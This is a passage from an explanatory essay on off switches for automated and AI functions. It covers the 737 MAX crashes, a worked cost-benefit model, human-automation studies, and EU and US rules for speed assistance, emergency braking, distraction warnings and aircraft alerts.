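By the time of the Ethiopian flight, Boeing and the FAA had told pilots to use the cutout switches if this happened. Ethiopia's preliminary report, published in April 2019, shows that the crew did so soon after MCAS began to push the nose down. The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, which they needed to reverse the trim MCAS had already applied.

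The pilots could now move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand. The aircraft was flying very fast, partly because the engines were still at take-off power, and the air pressed so hard on the tail that the pilots could not turn the wheel. After about two and a half minutes, they apparently reconnected the motor and trimmed the nose up briefly. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

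| Flight | Knew about MCAS | Used the cutout switches | Regained control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous night | No | Yes, with a third pilot's help | Yes |
| Lion Air 610 | No | No | No |
| Ethiopian 302 | Yes, from the bulletins after the first crash | Yes | No |

Earlier 737s had one cutout switch for the automatic trim and another for the pilots' electric trim. On the MAX, either switch turned off both. With the older arrangement, the Ethiopian crew might have been able to switch off the faulty automatic trim and still use the electric trim to raise the nose.

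To use an off switch, a person has to know that the function exists, recognise it as the cause of the problem and reach the switch in time. They must then be able to do the job without the function, starting from the situation it has created. The Lion Air crew did not identify the cause. The Ethiopian crew did, but using the switch left them without a practical way to recover. In Tempe, the operator had controls within reach but did not look up in time to use them.

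An AI function can make the diagnosis even harder. MCAS followed a fixed rule, and engineers could trace its behaviour to one bad sensor. A trained model can make a mistake when every sensor is working and may behave correctly a moment later. A driver whose car suddenly brakes or steers may not know which function is responsible and could switch off the wrong one.

In September 2019, the NTSB recommended that the FAA have Boeing review safety assessments that assumed pilots would react immediately and correctly, and account for other alarms that might sound at the same time. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required changes to MCAS. The function now compares two sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. These changes make crews less likely to need the cutout switches and give them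 more time if they do.

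## Weighing the benefit of a switch against its risk

The value of a switch depends on how much more often users turn a function off when it is faulty than when it is sound.

A small model makes this comparison of benefit and risk precise, though it is only an illustration and its numbers are invented. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used similar reasoning to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their rule depends on the error rates of both, how bad each kind of error is, and how often failures occur.

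### A model of the switch

Suppose an AI function is faulty for a share q of the time. Leaving it on then does net harm C per hour, compared with having it off. The rest of the time it gives a net benefit B per hour. The user switches it off with probability s when it is faulty and with probability r when it is sound. Compared with the same function without a switch, the switch adds this much per hour:

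q × s × C − (1 − q) × r × B

The first part is the harm the user avoids and the second is the protection they lose. The switch therefore helps only if

s / r > (1 − q) × B / (q × C)

If a function is faulty 5% of the time, with C = 40 and B = 10, the right-hand side is 9.5 / 2 = 4.75, so the user must be at least 4.75 times as likely to switch the function off when it is faulty as when it is sound. If the user has it off for 60% of the faulty time and 10% of the sound time, the switch adds 1.20 − 0.95 = 0.25 per hour. If they have it off for 30% of the sound time instead, the switch reduces the net benefit by 1.65 per hour. The switch breaks even when the function is off for about 12.6% of the sound time.

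Without a switch, this function is worth 7.5 per hour. A user who operated the switch perfectly would avoid all the harm, raising that value by only 2, while a user who turned the function off and forgot about it would lose all 7.5. For a function that is usually right, a switch can therefore do much more damage than good.

If the threshold is below 1, even a user who switches the function off at random can expect to benefit. But the threshold is below 1 only when the function does more harm than good on average, and then the provider should repair or withdraw it.

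Real users tend to err in both directions. They often fail to notice faults, which keeps s low. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, add that people may keep relying on a poor aid when they would do better to ignore it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people also rely on highly reliable automation less than its reliability warrants, which suggests that r is rarely zero.

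### How design changes the result

Designers can change both probabilities. The table starts from the user who has the function off for 30% of the sound time. The effect of each measure is again an assumption.

| Design | s | r | Switch adds per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain switch | 0.6 | 0.3 | −1.65 |
| Switch with reset | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.05 |
| Switch with better fault indication | 0.8 | 0.15 | +0.18 |
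| Switch plus mute button | 0.6 | 0.1 off, 0.2 muted | −0.70 |

A reset turns the function back on at the next start, so it mainly helps users who have forgotten that they switched it off. But it also turns a faulty function back on. A driver whose route to work has a wrong map entry has to switch the function off again every morning, and on some mornings won't bother. If that lowered s to 0.4, the switch with a reset would lead to a net loss of 0.15 per hour, which is still much better than the plain switch.

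Better fault indication shows users when to doubt the function. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which people worked with AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the confidence separated them, the more often a person and an AI together were more accurate than either alone.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, more transparent advice raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 88% to 94%, but did not significantly improve their rejection of wrong advice. In the model's terms, it lowered r without significantly changing s. In a study by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots did no better overall with a traffic alert that had an extra "maybe" level than with a simple on-off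 alert.

A mute button gives users who only want quiet an alternative to switching the function off. Under the table's assumptions, these users mute the function for two thirds of the time they would otherwise switch it off because of its sound, and a muted function keeps half its benefit. Muting then removes more than half of the loss, but not all of it.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that users heed a function when it is on. If false alarms have led them to ignore it, they have already lost much of B, so they lose less by switching it off than the formula implies. B is also larger when nothing replaces the function, as at Southall.

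The model gives all sound hours the same weight, but an hour without emergency braking is worse in city traffic than on an empty road. It also leaves out the distraction of searching a menu while driving, and any skill that users gain or lose while the function is off.

The switch may also affect whether people accept the function. Essential Evidence 4 Scotland's *Adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance in UK Vehicles* (2024) summarises a study in which stakeholders considered voluntary and overridable systems important for public acceptance. If a country gets speed assistance only because drivers can turn it off, the fair comparison is with cars that have no speed assistance, which makes the switch look much better.

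### How reliable does an aid have to be?

Researchers often cite 70% as the reliability, or share of correct judgements, below which an imperfect aid is worse than none. The figure comes from a 2007 synthesis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid significantly improved performance, significantly worsened it or made no significant difference. Then they fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, and it crossed zero at 70%.

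*Separation Management*, a 2012 technical note for the FAA, gives the 95% confidence interval for break-even reliability as 63% to 77%. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, who wrote the note, also repeated the analysis with a different selection of studies, using effect sizes instead of only statistical significance. This put the break-even point at 65%, with a wider interval of 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

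The evidence that poor aids do harm is also narrow. Only two of the 12 studies in the new analysis found that an aid made performance worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the gauge experiment. Without those two studies, the line would not have crossed zero within the range of the data.

*Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) reports a later experiment in which 65 students watched engine gauges while doing two other tasks in a flight simulation. The weakest alarm caught only 68.75% of failures, just under the supposed limit. Students with this alarm still monitored better than those without one, but they had to pay more attention to the gauges, and their relative performance on another task suffered. Whether that alarm is worth having on therefore depends on how much the other task matters.

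In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked students to sort shapes with an aid that was right either 82% or 50% of the time. The 50% aid made them slower than having no aid, while the 82% aid did not significantly change their speed.

Experts might need a more accurate aid than students do. Most participants in these studies were not experts, and Rein and colleagues point out that experienced air traffic controllers already perform well without help. An aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time could still make them perform worse.

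A bigger problem with the 70% figure is that it depends on how reliability is defined. Rein and colleagues examined software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Its best version was 96% reliable if they counted all the harmless encounters it had correctly ignored, and 19% reliable if they counted none of them. The same tool can score above or below 70% depending on how many harmless encounters the evaluator includes.

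This makes the 70% figure almost useless for rare hazards. If one scene in 1,000 contains a hazard, as in the earlier worked example, a function that never warned anyone would be 99.9% reliable.

Comparing similar users with and without the function is more informative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI outperformed people without it by about half a standard deviation on average. The gain was larger where the AI alone outperformed the human alone. An aid that is right 75% of the time can therefore help a novice who is right 60% of the time but be useless to an expert who is right 95% of the time.

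In experiments that tested people alone, the AI alone, and the two together, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Some of that shortfall probably comes from people rejecting good outputs, and a switch does harm when people use it to do the same. The results varied widely, so the average can't be used to predict the result for a particular product.

### Arguments that do not depend on expected harm

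Even a perfect calculation of harm wouldn't settle who should have the switch, because it leaves out who is to blame, who bears the risk and who has a reason to cheat.

If the law holds a driver responsible for what the car does, the driver should be able to stop the car from doing it. Philosophers commonly hold someone responsible only if the person's actions contributed to the outcome and the person understood the situation well enough. If a function brakes for no reason and the driver can't stop it, the driver's actions didn't contribute to the outcome.

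In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how much choice people need to feel responsible. In their experiment, 274 people supervised a delivery drone through ten emergencies, each with six possible actions. For some participants, a simulated AI blocked all but four, two or one of the actions. Those left with one felt less responsible for a crash, but they decided faster and more accurately. Two options were enough to restore the feeling of responsibility, and having four or six did not increase it significantly.

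The experiment measured feelings in a simulation without real consequences, and the AI always blocked the least suitable actions. Still, the results suggest that the argument from responsibility supports giving users some real control, but not necessarily an off switch. Being able to override a single output may be enough.

A switch can also be a way of shifting blame, which is a problem for this argument. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for failures they could barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. One case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, and their instruments led them to think there was too much water. They turned off the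 emergency pumps that the automatic safety system had started, and over a third of the reactor core melted.

News coverage blamed the operators. They had used a switch in a way that made the accident worse, but they lacked the information they needed to use it well. A provider could similarly say that a driver was free to turn off a faulty function, even if the driver could not have known it was faulty. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes an alternative in which people control a system's purpose and operating boundaries instead of its every movement. An organisation can exercise this control on behalf of its operators and then take responsibility for it.

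Pedestrians never agreed to the risk a driver creates by turning off a speed warning. This is a reason to restrict the switch even if its total effect is positive, because the total can be positive while risk is transferred to other people. Suppose that, in the model, other road users receive 8 of the 10 units of benefit, and the driver bears 35 of the 40 units of harm, mostly as annoyance and distraction. At r = 0.1, the driver gains 0.86 per hour from having the switch and everyone else loses 0.61, so the total is still +0.25.

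But other road users didn't agree to the function's errors either. A car that brakes hard for a crossroads that isn't there endangers the people behind it. If other road users bore 35 of the 40 units of harm and the driver 5, they would gain 0.29 per hour from the driver's switch. Lack of consent can therefore be a reason for a switch as well as against one. Because third parties haven't consented, designers should calculate the effect on them separately, and shouldn't let the driver's convenience offset it.

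It is hard to justify letting users switch off a function that monitors them for lapses, because they have a conflict of interest. The operator in Tempe, for example, would have found an alert about her distraction most unwelcome when she most needed it.

A driver who has a motive to disable an attention monitor may still have true complaints about it. Often only the driver knows that they were checking a mirror and not daydreaming. Taking the switch away from the driver can replace one conflict of interest with another, because whoever controls it instead will have interests of their own. A haulage company may want the footage to discipline drivers, and a carmaker may want the points that crash-test bodies award for monitoring.

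### Speed assistance that misreads signs

In Thatcham's tests, the MG failed to show the correct speed limit over 8.7% of the distance and the BMW over 1.6%. For an off switch to break even, the MG's driver would have to be about 10 times as likely to use it during errors as at other times, and the BMW's driver about 61 times as likely. These figures assume that the shares of distance are also shares of time, and that an hour of wrong readings does as much harm as an hour of correct ones does good.

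A driver can achieve such a ratio by muting or overriding a single false reading, but is unlikely to achieve it by switching the function off for the rest of the trip.

The case for an immediate override is stronger for speed control than for a warning, because false braking endangers the people behind, while a false beep mainly bothers the driver. Drivers are also responsible for obeying the real limit, so they need to be able to correct the car when it holds them to a wrong one.

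Drivers also say they are less willing to keep stronger systems on. In an IIHS survey, over 60% agreed that they would accept a speed warning or keep it on, compared with about half for a limiter or an accelerator pedal that pushes back. After adjustment for other factors, drivers were 21% more likely to say they would keep the pedal on than the limiter. IIHS also found that a low share of audible speed alerts were switched on in real cars, which is a reason to doubt these stated intentions.

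### An image reader with many false positives

The 70% rule would be a poor guide for a hospital whose AI marks many harmless spots on scans, because highlighting can help people even when it is often wrong. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) reports an industrial inspection experiment in which people found faults faster and more accurately when an AI that was only 70% reliable highlighted the suspicious area. An AI that gave its result without highlighting brought no clear benefit. A highlighted area is quick to check, so a false one wastes little time.

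In medicine, a false positive can lead to an unnecessary procedure, not just an extra glance. The weaker of the two colonoscopy systems in Seoul led to more needless removals of tissue and did not improve detection. For such a system, B is roughly zero or negative, so the hospital should turn it off for everyone, whatever the ratio of s to r.

As with the sepsis model, an individual doctor could hardly have discovered this. Averages can also hide differences between doctors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which AI assistance unpredictably helped some doctors and made others worse. A hospital could in principle measure each doctor's performance with and without the AI and turn it on or off for each one, but it would need many cases per doctor to tell a real difference from chance.

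The doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis and so must be free to reject any mark the AI makes on the image, but this doesn't require an off switch. The patient, who bears the consequences, benefits both when the doctor rejects false marks and when correct marks draw the doctor's attention.

### A gas-leak shutdown

Suppose an AI function detects gas in an industrial plant and shuts the process down. It is faulty 1% of the time, and each faulty hour costs 20 units in lost production. A leak occurs once in 10,000 hours on average and would do a million units of damage without a shutdown. The function is then worth 100 units for each hour it works properly, and the threshold is 495.

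No operator under pressure could be trusted to be 495 times as likely to switch off a faulty detector as a sound one. The operators at Three Mile Island were trained, yet they turned off equipment they needed. An unrestricted switch in the control room would be indefensible here, especially because workers and neighbours would bear much of the risk while the company saved the cost of false shutdowns.

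Yet the plant still has to service its sensors, and a sensor under test may report gas that isn't there. The plant can solve this by putting other protection in place before it switches off the AI function. If portable detectors and a person on watch would catch 95% of leaks, only 5 units per hour depend on the AI function, and the threshold falls from 495 to about 25. Planned maintenance can meet that threshold because the staff know in advance when the readings will be wrong and when the work will end.

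A false shutdown is also less worrying than a false steering correction, as long as the process comes to rest in a safe state. If a sudden stop would damage the plant or endanger people, C would be much higher and the operators would need a way to delay the shutdown.

### A driver-distraction monitor

For a distraction monitor, the basic model is too optimistic. Suppose the monitor is off for 10% of the sound time, as in the original example, and the driver is distracted for exactly a tenth of that time. All of the benefit comes from those moments. If the driver switches the monitor off at random, they lose 0.95 per hour. If they switch it off whenever they want to look at their phone, they lose the entire 9.5. The switch then reduces the net benefit by 8.3 per hour instead of increasing it by 0.25, although s and r are the same.

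A monitor that only warns the driver is the clearest case against giving the user a lasting off switch. Pedestrians bear part of the risk of turning it off, and the argument from responsibility is weak because the monitor leaves every decision to the driver.

The driver still needs relief from false alarms. A brief mute would provide it with little added risk, since a driver who wanted to watch a show would have to keep pressing the button. A monitor that often mistakes a look over the shoulder for distraction needs a better model or a higher threshold, and drivers' complaints are useful evidence of this problem.

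The carmaker could address much of the objection to being filmed by processing the images inside the car and deleting them immediately. The driver could then refuse recording and transmission without turning off the warning.

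## How cars and aircraft limit the use of the switch

Most rules for cars and aircraft allow users to switch functions off, but with limits. They regulate how much the user can turn off at once, how much effort it takes and how long the function stays off. They also cover whether the user can mute the sound without turning off the function, whether the off state is visible, and whether there may be a switch at all. In the earlier model, most of these limits should lower r, the share of time users have the function off when it is working properly, but they also risk lowering s, the share of time it is off when it is faulty.

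The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) is the main law for cars in the EU. It makes speed assistance, emergency braking, lane keeping and several other functions compulsory and sets basic conditions for switching them off. The European Commission has added detailed rules for individual functions. In the United States, carmakers don't have to meet the national standard for emergency braking until 2029 at the earliest.

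| Function | Off switch | Effort to switch off | At the next start | Silencing only the sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed assistance (EU) | Compulsory | No minimum | On again | Carmaker may allow it |
| Emergency braking (EU) | Allowed | A sequence of actions | On again | Must be easy |
| Emergency lane keeping (EU) | Allowed | At least two deliberate actions | On again | Must be easy |
| Distraction warning (EU) | Compulsory, for the warning or the whole system | No minimum | On again | No specific rule |
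| Event data recorder (EU) | Forbidden | – | – | – |
| Emergency braking (US) | Forbidden, with exceptions | – | On again, with one exception | Apparently forbidden |

### One function at a time

EU law lets drivers switch off emergency braking and lane keeping only one at a time, because a single "assistance off" button would also turn off emergency braking for drivers who only object to lane keeping. The same condition applies to trucks and buses, where it covers emergency braking, lane departure warning and the systems that detect pedestrians and cyclists close to the vehicle.

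The law sets no such condition for speed assistance or the distraction warning, so a driver may switch both off together if the carmaker provides a shared control.

### How much effort it takes

The speed-assistance rules set no minimum effort for turning the function off, so a carmaker can let drivers do it with one press of a button. However, the European Commission requires that turning it back on take no more actions than turning it off. This prevents carmakers from putting "off" on the steering wheel and hiding "on" in a menu.

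Emergency braking and lane keeping are harder to switch off. The law requires "a sequence of actions". For lane keeping, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) specifies at least two deliberate actions, such as pressing a button and holding it down, or selecting a menu option and confirming it.

Requiring a little extra effort to turn lane keeping off prevents drivers from doing so by brushing against a button, but it won't stop anyone who wants the function off because they dislike it. Requiring much more effort would hinder drivers who need to turn it off quickly, as in roadworks.

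### How long it stays off

All four EU functions with a switch have to return to normal operation whenever someone starts the car by activating the "vehicle master control switch", which brings the car's electronics from off to normal operation. The carmaker may have speed assistance return only if someone has also opened the driver's door. A driver who turns the car off at a level crossing then doesn't have to switch speed assistance off again, while a person who borrows the car still has it working.

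If a function switches back on only when the car is next started, it can stay off for the rest of the current trip. A driver who turns off lane keeping for two kilometres of roadworks and then drives another 300 km without stopping has no lane keeping for all that distance, unless they remember to turn it back on. Switching it back on automatically after a set time or distance would suit this driver better. The rules for the distraction warning explicitly allow carmakers to add further conditions for switching it back on automatically.

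The lane-keeping rules also let the car itself turn the function off, for example when it is towing a trailer, but it must restore lane keeping as soon as the reason has gone. This is better than waiting for the next start, but it only works if the car can detect that the reason has gone. A car can detect that it is no longer towing a trailer, but it usually can't detect why a driver pressed the button, so in that case lane keeping comes back on at the next start.

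The EU also requires carmakers to report the share of time or distance driven with speed assistance on and off, separately for sound, vibration, pedal feedback and speed control. They must also report how often drivers override the detected limit and how long the system stays on before the driver turns it off. National authorities had to pass the combined figures, which driver surveys can't supply, to the European Commission in July 2024 and at least every six months for the next two years.

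### Silencing the sound

EU law requires that drivers can easily mute the audible warnings for emergency braking and lane keeping without turning off anything else. A driver who mutes the lane departure warning must still get its other signals and the steering correction. Muting is thus easier than switching off the function, which encourages drivers who only want quiet to make the less harmful choice.

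Drivers have less of a right to silence speed assistance warnings. The carmaker may offer a button that ends a single warning, or a mode that shows warnings without sound or vibration, but doesn't have to. Before the rules were final, ETSC called on the European Commission to remove the "cascading" acoustic warning, in which sound follows a visual signal, so that drivers would accept the system. The final rules kept it as an option.

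IIHS found far fewer cars with audible speed alerts switched on than with visual ones, so a guaranteed mute button would probably help most in speed assistance. The five-second limit on the sound partly makes up for the lack of one, but the five seconds start again each time the car misreads a sign, which can happen several times on one trip.

### Fewer reasons to switch off

A regulator can make the function less annoying instead of making the switch harder to use. The European Commission did this for lane keeping and explained why in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs giving the reasons for an EU law.

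Drivers are allowed to cross dashed lane markings, and current systems have particular difficulty detecting whether a crossing is intentional. A car that steers back every time will often work against a driver who is changing lanes or passing a parked car. The European Commission reasoned that drivers might then switch the system off and lose its protection altogether. The rules therefore require the car to correct its path only at solid lines, and a warning is enough at dashed ones.

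Lane keeping that steers only at solid lines deliberately gives up some protection. Many rural roads have a dashed line between the two directions of traffic, and a tired driver who drifts across it may hit an oncoming car. Whether drivers are safer overall depends on how much less often they switch the system off. Suppose lane keeping that steers at all lines provides 10 units of benefit per hour and drivers have it off 30% of the time, so that they get 7. If steering only at solid lines lowers the benefit to 9 but cuts the time off to 10%, drivers get 8.1. If the time off falls only to 25%, they get 6.75, which is less than with the stricter system.

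The recital gives no figures for this response, so the European Commission's argument is plausible but untested. The rule is also only a minimum, so a carmaker whose system can distinguish a drift from a lane change may still have it steer at dashed lines.

The rules require carmakers to minimise warnings and interventions when a driver intends the manoeuvre. The carmaker must document how its system recognises that intention. The organisation that tests the car then checks that the function still works when the car drifts unintentionally.

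### Showing that the function is off

When a driver turns off lane keeping or all speed assistance, a visual signal must stay on. If the driver has turned off only the speed warning or only the speed control, the signal may disappear after 10 seconds.

The 10-second signal is the weaker design. When only the warning is off, the car still displays the speed limit, so the dashboard looks normal. A driver who turned the warning off an hour ago may see the correct limit and assume the warning is still on.

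Carmakers may use the failure light to show that someone has switched off speed assistance or lane keeping. The driver can tell from the light that the protection is missing, but not whether they need to press a button or visit a garage to restore it.

The speed-assistance rules treat uncertainty separately from failure. If the car can't determine the limit, it must show a distinct signal, and if it displays an assumed limit, it must show a question mark next to the number. The driver can then doubt one reading without switching off the function. The question mark won't help behind the truck with the "60" on its tarpaulin, though, because the camera has read a clear number.

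### The distraction warning

The newest of these functions is the distraction warning. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, it became compulsory for new vehicle types on 7 July 2024 and for all new vehicles on 7 July 2026.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) defines distraction by where the driver looks. The area it treats as critical is more than 30 degrees below eye level and includes the driver's lap and much of the centre console. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who looks there for 3.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 49 metres in that time. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. The car may take another 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions, such as when something about the driver or the surroundings affects the system.

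By default, the critical area excludes the windows and everything more than 55 degrees to either side. Looking over the shoulder should therefore not trigger the warning, which removes one of the more justified complaints about such monitors.

Carmakers must let the driver switch off either the warning or the whole system, and may offer both options. Whatever the driver switches off comes back on at the next start. The rules on controls don't set a minimum effort for switching off or require a signal that the warning is off.

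This is lenient for a function that monitors the driver. A person who plans to read messages on the motorway can turn the warning off again at the start of every trip. But the reset at each start protects drivers who turned the warning off once because of a false alarm and would otherwise have forgotten to turn it back on.

The EU's rules on drowsiness warnings are formally stricter. Drivers can't switch off the monitoring, but carmakers may let them switch off the warnings. This hardly helps a driver who is falling asleep, since monitoring without a warning won't wake them. But it can help other functions. In cars that use the monitoring camera to tell a deliberate lane change from a drift, lane keeping still gets the information it needs when only the warning is off. For the same reason, it would be better for carmakers to let drivers switch off the distraction warning and not the whole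 system.

Privacy rules address much of the objection to being filmed. The European Parliament and Council require the system to delete its data immediately after processing and keep it from third parties. The detailed rules also require the system to work without using facial recognition or other means to identify the driver.

Other countries may soon adopt the same approach. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025) records that in March 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation based on the EU's.

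### A recorder without a switch

An event data recorder stores what a car was doing shortly before, during and after a collision. EU law requires that these recorders "cannot be deactivated". This rule is easier to justify for a recorder than for a warning. The recorder makes no sound and doesn't operate the brakes, so even a faulty one doesn't distract the driver. But a driver who has caused a crash would have an obvious reason to want it off.

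The law instead protects privacy by requiring the recorder to keep its data anonymous and by allowing authorities to use the data only for accident research and analysis.

The recorder must also store the state of the car's safety systems, so investigators should be able to see whether emergency braking was active when the car crashed.

### Emergency braking in the United States

The United States plans to forbid an off switch for automatic emergency braking, which EU drivers may turn off. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (FMVSS 127, current eCFR text) bars carmakers from providing a control that takes the system below the required performance. The standard requires an audible collision warning, so the ban apparently covers a mute button too. Drivers may still adjust the system as long as every setting meets the standard.

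Police vehicles may have a secure switch that turns off emergency braking. In other vehicles, emergency braking may turn off in low-range four-wheel drive, in a towing mode, or when the driver activates another system that would interfere with it. It must turn back on at the next start, unless the driver left the vehicle in low-range four-wheel drive.

Carmakers asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, to allow a manual switch for turning off automatic emergency braking. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out their arguments and rejects them. Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, said automatic braking could be inappropriate or dangerous in some situations. Their examples included parades, support cars in cycling races,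 off-road driving around obstacles, road infrastructure that causes false braking, and a kayak on the roof that sticks out over the windscreen and interferes with the sensors.

NHTSA answered that a well-designed system would detect the kayak and turn itself off. It considered the exceptions for other vehicle systems broad enough to cover the off-road vehicles the industry had in mind. It also rejected racing as a reason for a switch, because a car built for public roads must meet the minimum safety requirements even if its owner also drives it on a track.

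The American approach relies on the car to diagnose itself. The system must continuously check for malfunctions and blocked sensors, and it may reduce its performance or shut down when it finds one, provided it tells the driver. This works for a dirty camera, but not for a trained model that mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle when the hardware is working. NHTSA's reply on deactivation did not specifically address false braking caused by infrastructure, which is the industry's best argument for a switch.

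The standard limits false braking in two track tests, one of which uses a steel plate like those that cover holes in roadworks. In these tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, to the driver's own braking. But two tests can't represent all the bridges, signs and parked cars that a driver passes in a year.

Volkswagen also submitted data on more than 30,000 vehicles and 12 million trips in Europe, where drivers can switch emergency braking off. Drivers had deactivated the system more than 10 times in only 0.2% of the vehicles (about 60), and less than 0.005% of trips (about 600) involved a deactivation. A few drivers therefore probably did most of the switching off.

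The industry concluded that an off switch requiring several steps would hardly reduce the benefit of emergency braking. NHTSA was not persuaded, because roads and drivers' habits differ between Europe and the United States, and the petitioners had not shown that European data represent American behaviour.

That criticism of the data is fair, but even if American drivers switched the system off 100 times as often as these data show, it would still be on in about 99.5% of trips. A better reason for caution is that American systems will have to work at higher speeds and may brake falsely more often, which could make drivers use the switch more. The possibility of more false braking also makes a switch more valuable. The data suggest that the European combination of a short procedure and a reset keeps emergency braking on nearly all the time, at least in these vehicles. They are also far more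 reassuring than the surveys in which drivers say they sometimes turn it off.

Neither side's prediction will be tested soon. The current compliance date is 1 September 2029 for most carmakers and a year later for small ones. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move these dates to 2031 and 2032. Despite the headline, the extension is not yet final.

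NHTSA justified the delay with preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. It is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Its announcement does not mention changing the ban on a switch, but such data could strengthen the case for allowing one.

The delay postpones the standard's safety benefits. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) cites the agency's estimate that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. It also reports that the industry group has challenged the standard in court and that the case has been on hold since February 2025.

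### Alerts and autopilots in aircraft

American rules for large aircraft make it hard for pilots to suppress a failed alert by mistake, and very easy to disconnect the autopilot.

The rule on alerts, 14 CFR 25.1322, lets pilots acknowledge and suppress the attention-getting part of an ordinary warning, such as a sound or a flashing light, unless that part has to be continuous. Under paragraph (d), designers must first prevent false and unnecessary alerts as far as they can. If the alerting function fails and produces an alert that interferes with flying the aircraft safely, the crew must have a way to suppress that alert's attention-getting part.

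The rule requires that pilots cannot operate this control "inadvertently or by habitual reflexive action" and that the cockpit shows clearly and unmistakably when the alert is suppressed.

The condition about reflexes exists because pilots silence ordinary alerts quickly so that they can think, and then deal with the cause. If the same gesture could suppress an alert for the rest of the flight, a pilot might lose a working warning out of habit. The display protects the crew later in the flight, including a pilot who was busy when a colleague suppressed the alert.

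A way to shut off false stall warnings could have helped the 737 MAX crews, because one such warning shook the captain's control column while they were trying to work out what was wrong. In December 2022 the US Congress required changes to the MAX fleet, including a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings.

Pilots don't need to be protected from disconnecting the autopilot by reflex. Under 14 CFR 25.1329, each pilot must have a quick-disconnect control on the control wheel or its equivalent, within reach while flying. The quick-disconnect control for automatic thrust must be on the thrust levers. When the autopilot disconnects, both pilots must get a visual and an audible warning, and under normal conditions the aircraft may deviate only slightly from its path. The autopilot must also not create a hazard if a pilot pushes against it without disconnecting it first.

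The difference makes sense given the consequences of a mistake. A pilot who accidentally disconnects the autopilot hears a warning at once, has the controls in hand and can reconnect it, whereas one who accidentally suppresses a working alert may not notice the mistake until the hazard arrives. If the autopilot is steering the aircraft towards the ground, every second spent on a guarded switch or a menu makes recovery harder.

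A quick disconnect helps only if it switches off the function causing the problem. MCAS, for example, was not part of the autopilot, so pilots could not switch it off with the disconnect button on the control wheel.

The EU's car rules have a similar effect because they separate overriding a function from switching it off. A driver must be able to override emergency braking and lane keeping immediately, for example by turning the wheel, but needs a longer procedure to turn them off for the rest of the trip. This is sensible for untrained users, who can stop an intervention that worries them without finding out which function caused it. The aircraft rules assume a trained crew and were not written for AI. European regulators are developing separate rules for AI in aviation.

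### When the function is wrong every day

Hurdles and resets are most annoying for people whose function is wrong every day. A commuter with a wrong map entry on the route has to switch speed assistance off 440 times a year, twice on each of 220 working days. Harris and colleagues quote the head of the American industry group, who said that the US braking standard "will endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". He was talking about the whole standard, but a commuter with a faulty function might say the same about a compulsory reset.

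The objection concerns safety as well as comfort. After a few weeks, the commuter automatically switches the function off whenever they start the car, even for a Sunday trip along roads where it works perfectly. Two deliberate actions can become a single habit that drivers perform without thinking, which is the kind of reflex the aircraft rule tries to prevent.

Supporters of the reset can answer that a switch without one is usually worse. Anyone who borrowed or bought the car would get a setting that its last driver had forgotten. In the earlier model, a switch with a reset did better than a plain one, even when the daily chore put users off. Volkswagen's data also suggest that few people repeatedly switch off emergency braking, although speed assistance makes more mistakes and more people probably switch it off repeatedly.

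The commuter should still have a better option than pressing the switch again. Since the error is in one place, a button that ends a single warning solves most of the problem. A carmaker could also let the driver report a wrong limit, then suppress the warning at that location until someone has checked the map. This would be much less risky than letting the driver switch off speed assistance permanently, provided the car still showed the limit and the suppression expired.

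If the carmaker offers neither a mute nor a correction, the objection stands, because the reset forces people to deal with the same error every day and the carmaker has little reason to fix it. EU law requires the European Commission to report by July 2027 on how convenient the compulsory safety systems are for users and on the error rate of speed assistance in real driving. The Commission can then propose changes to the law, which puts some pressure on carmakers. Repeated switch-offs at the same place are useful evidence for this review if somebody collects them.

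### Alarm shelving in process plants

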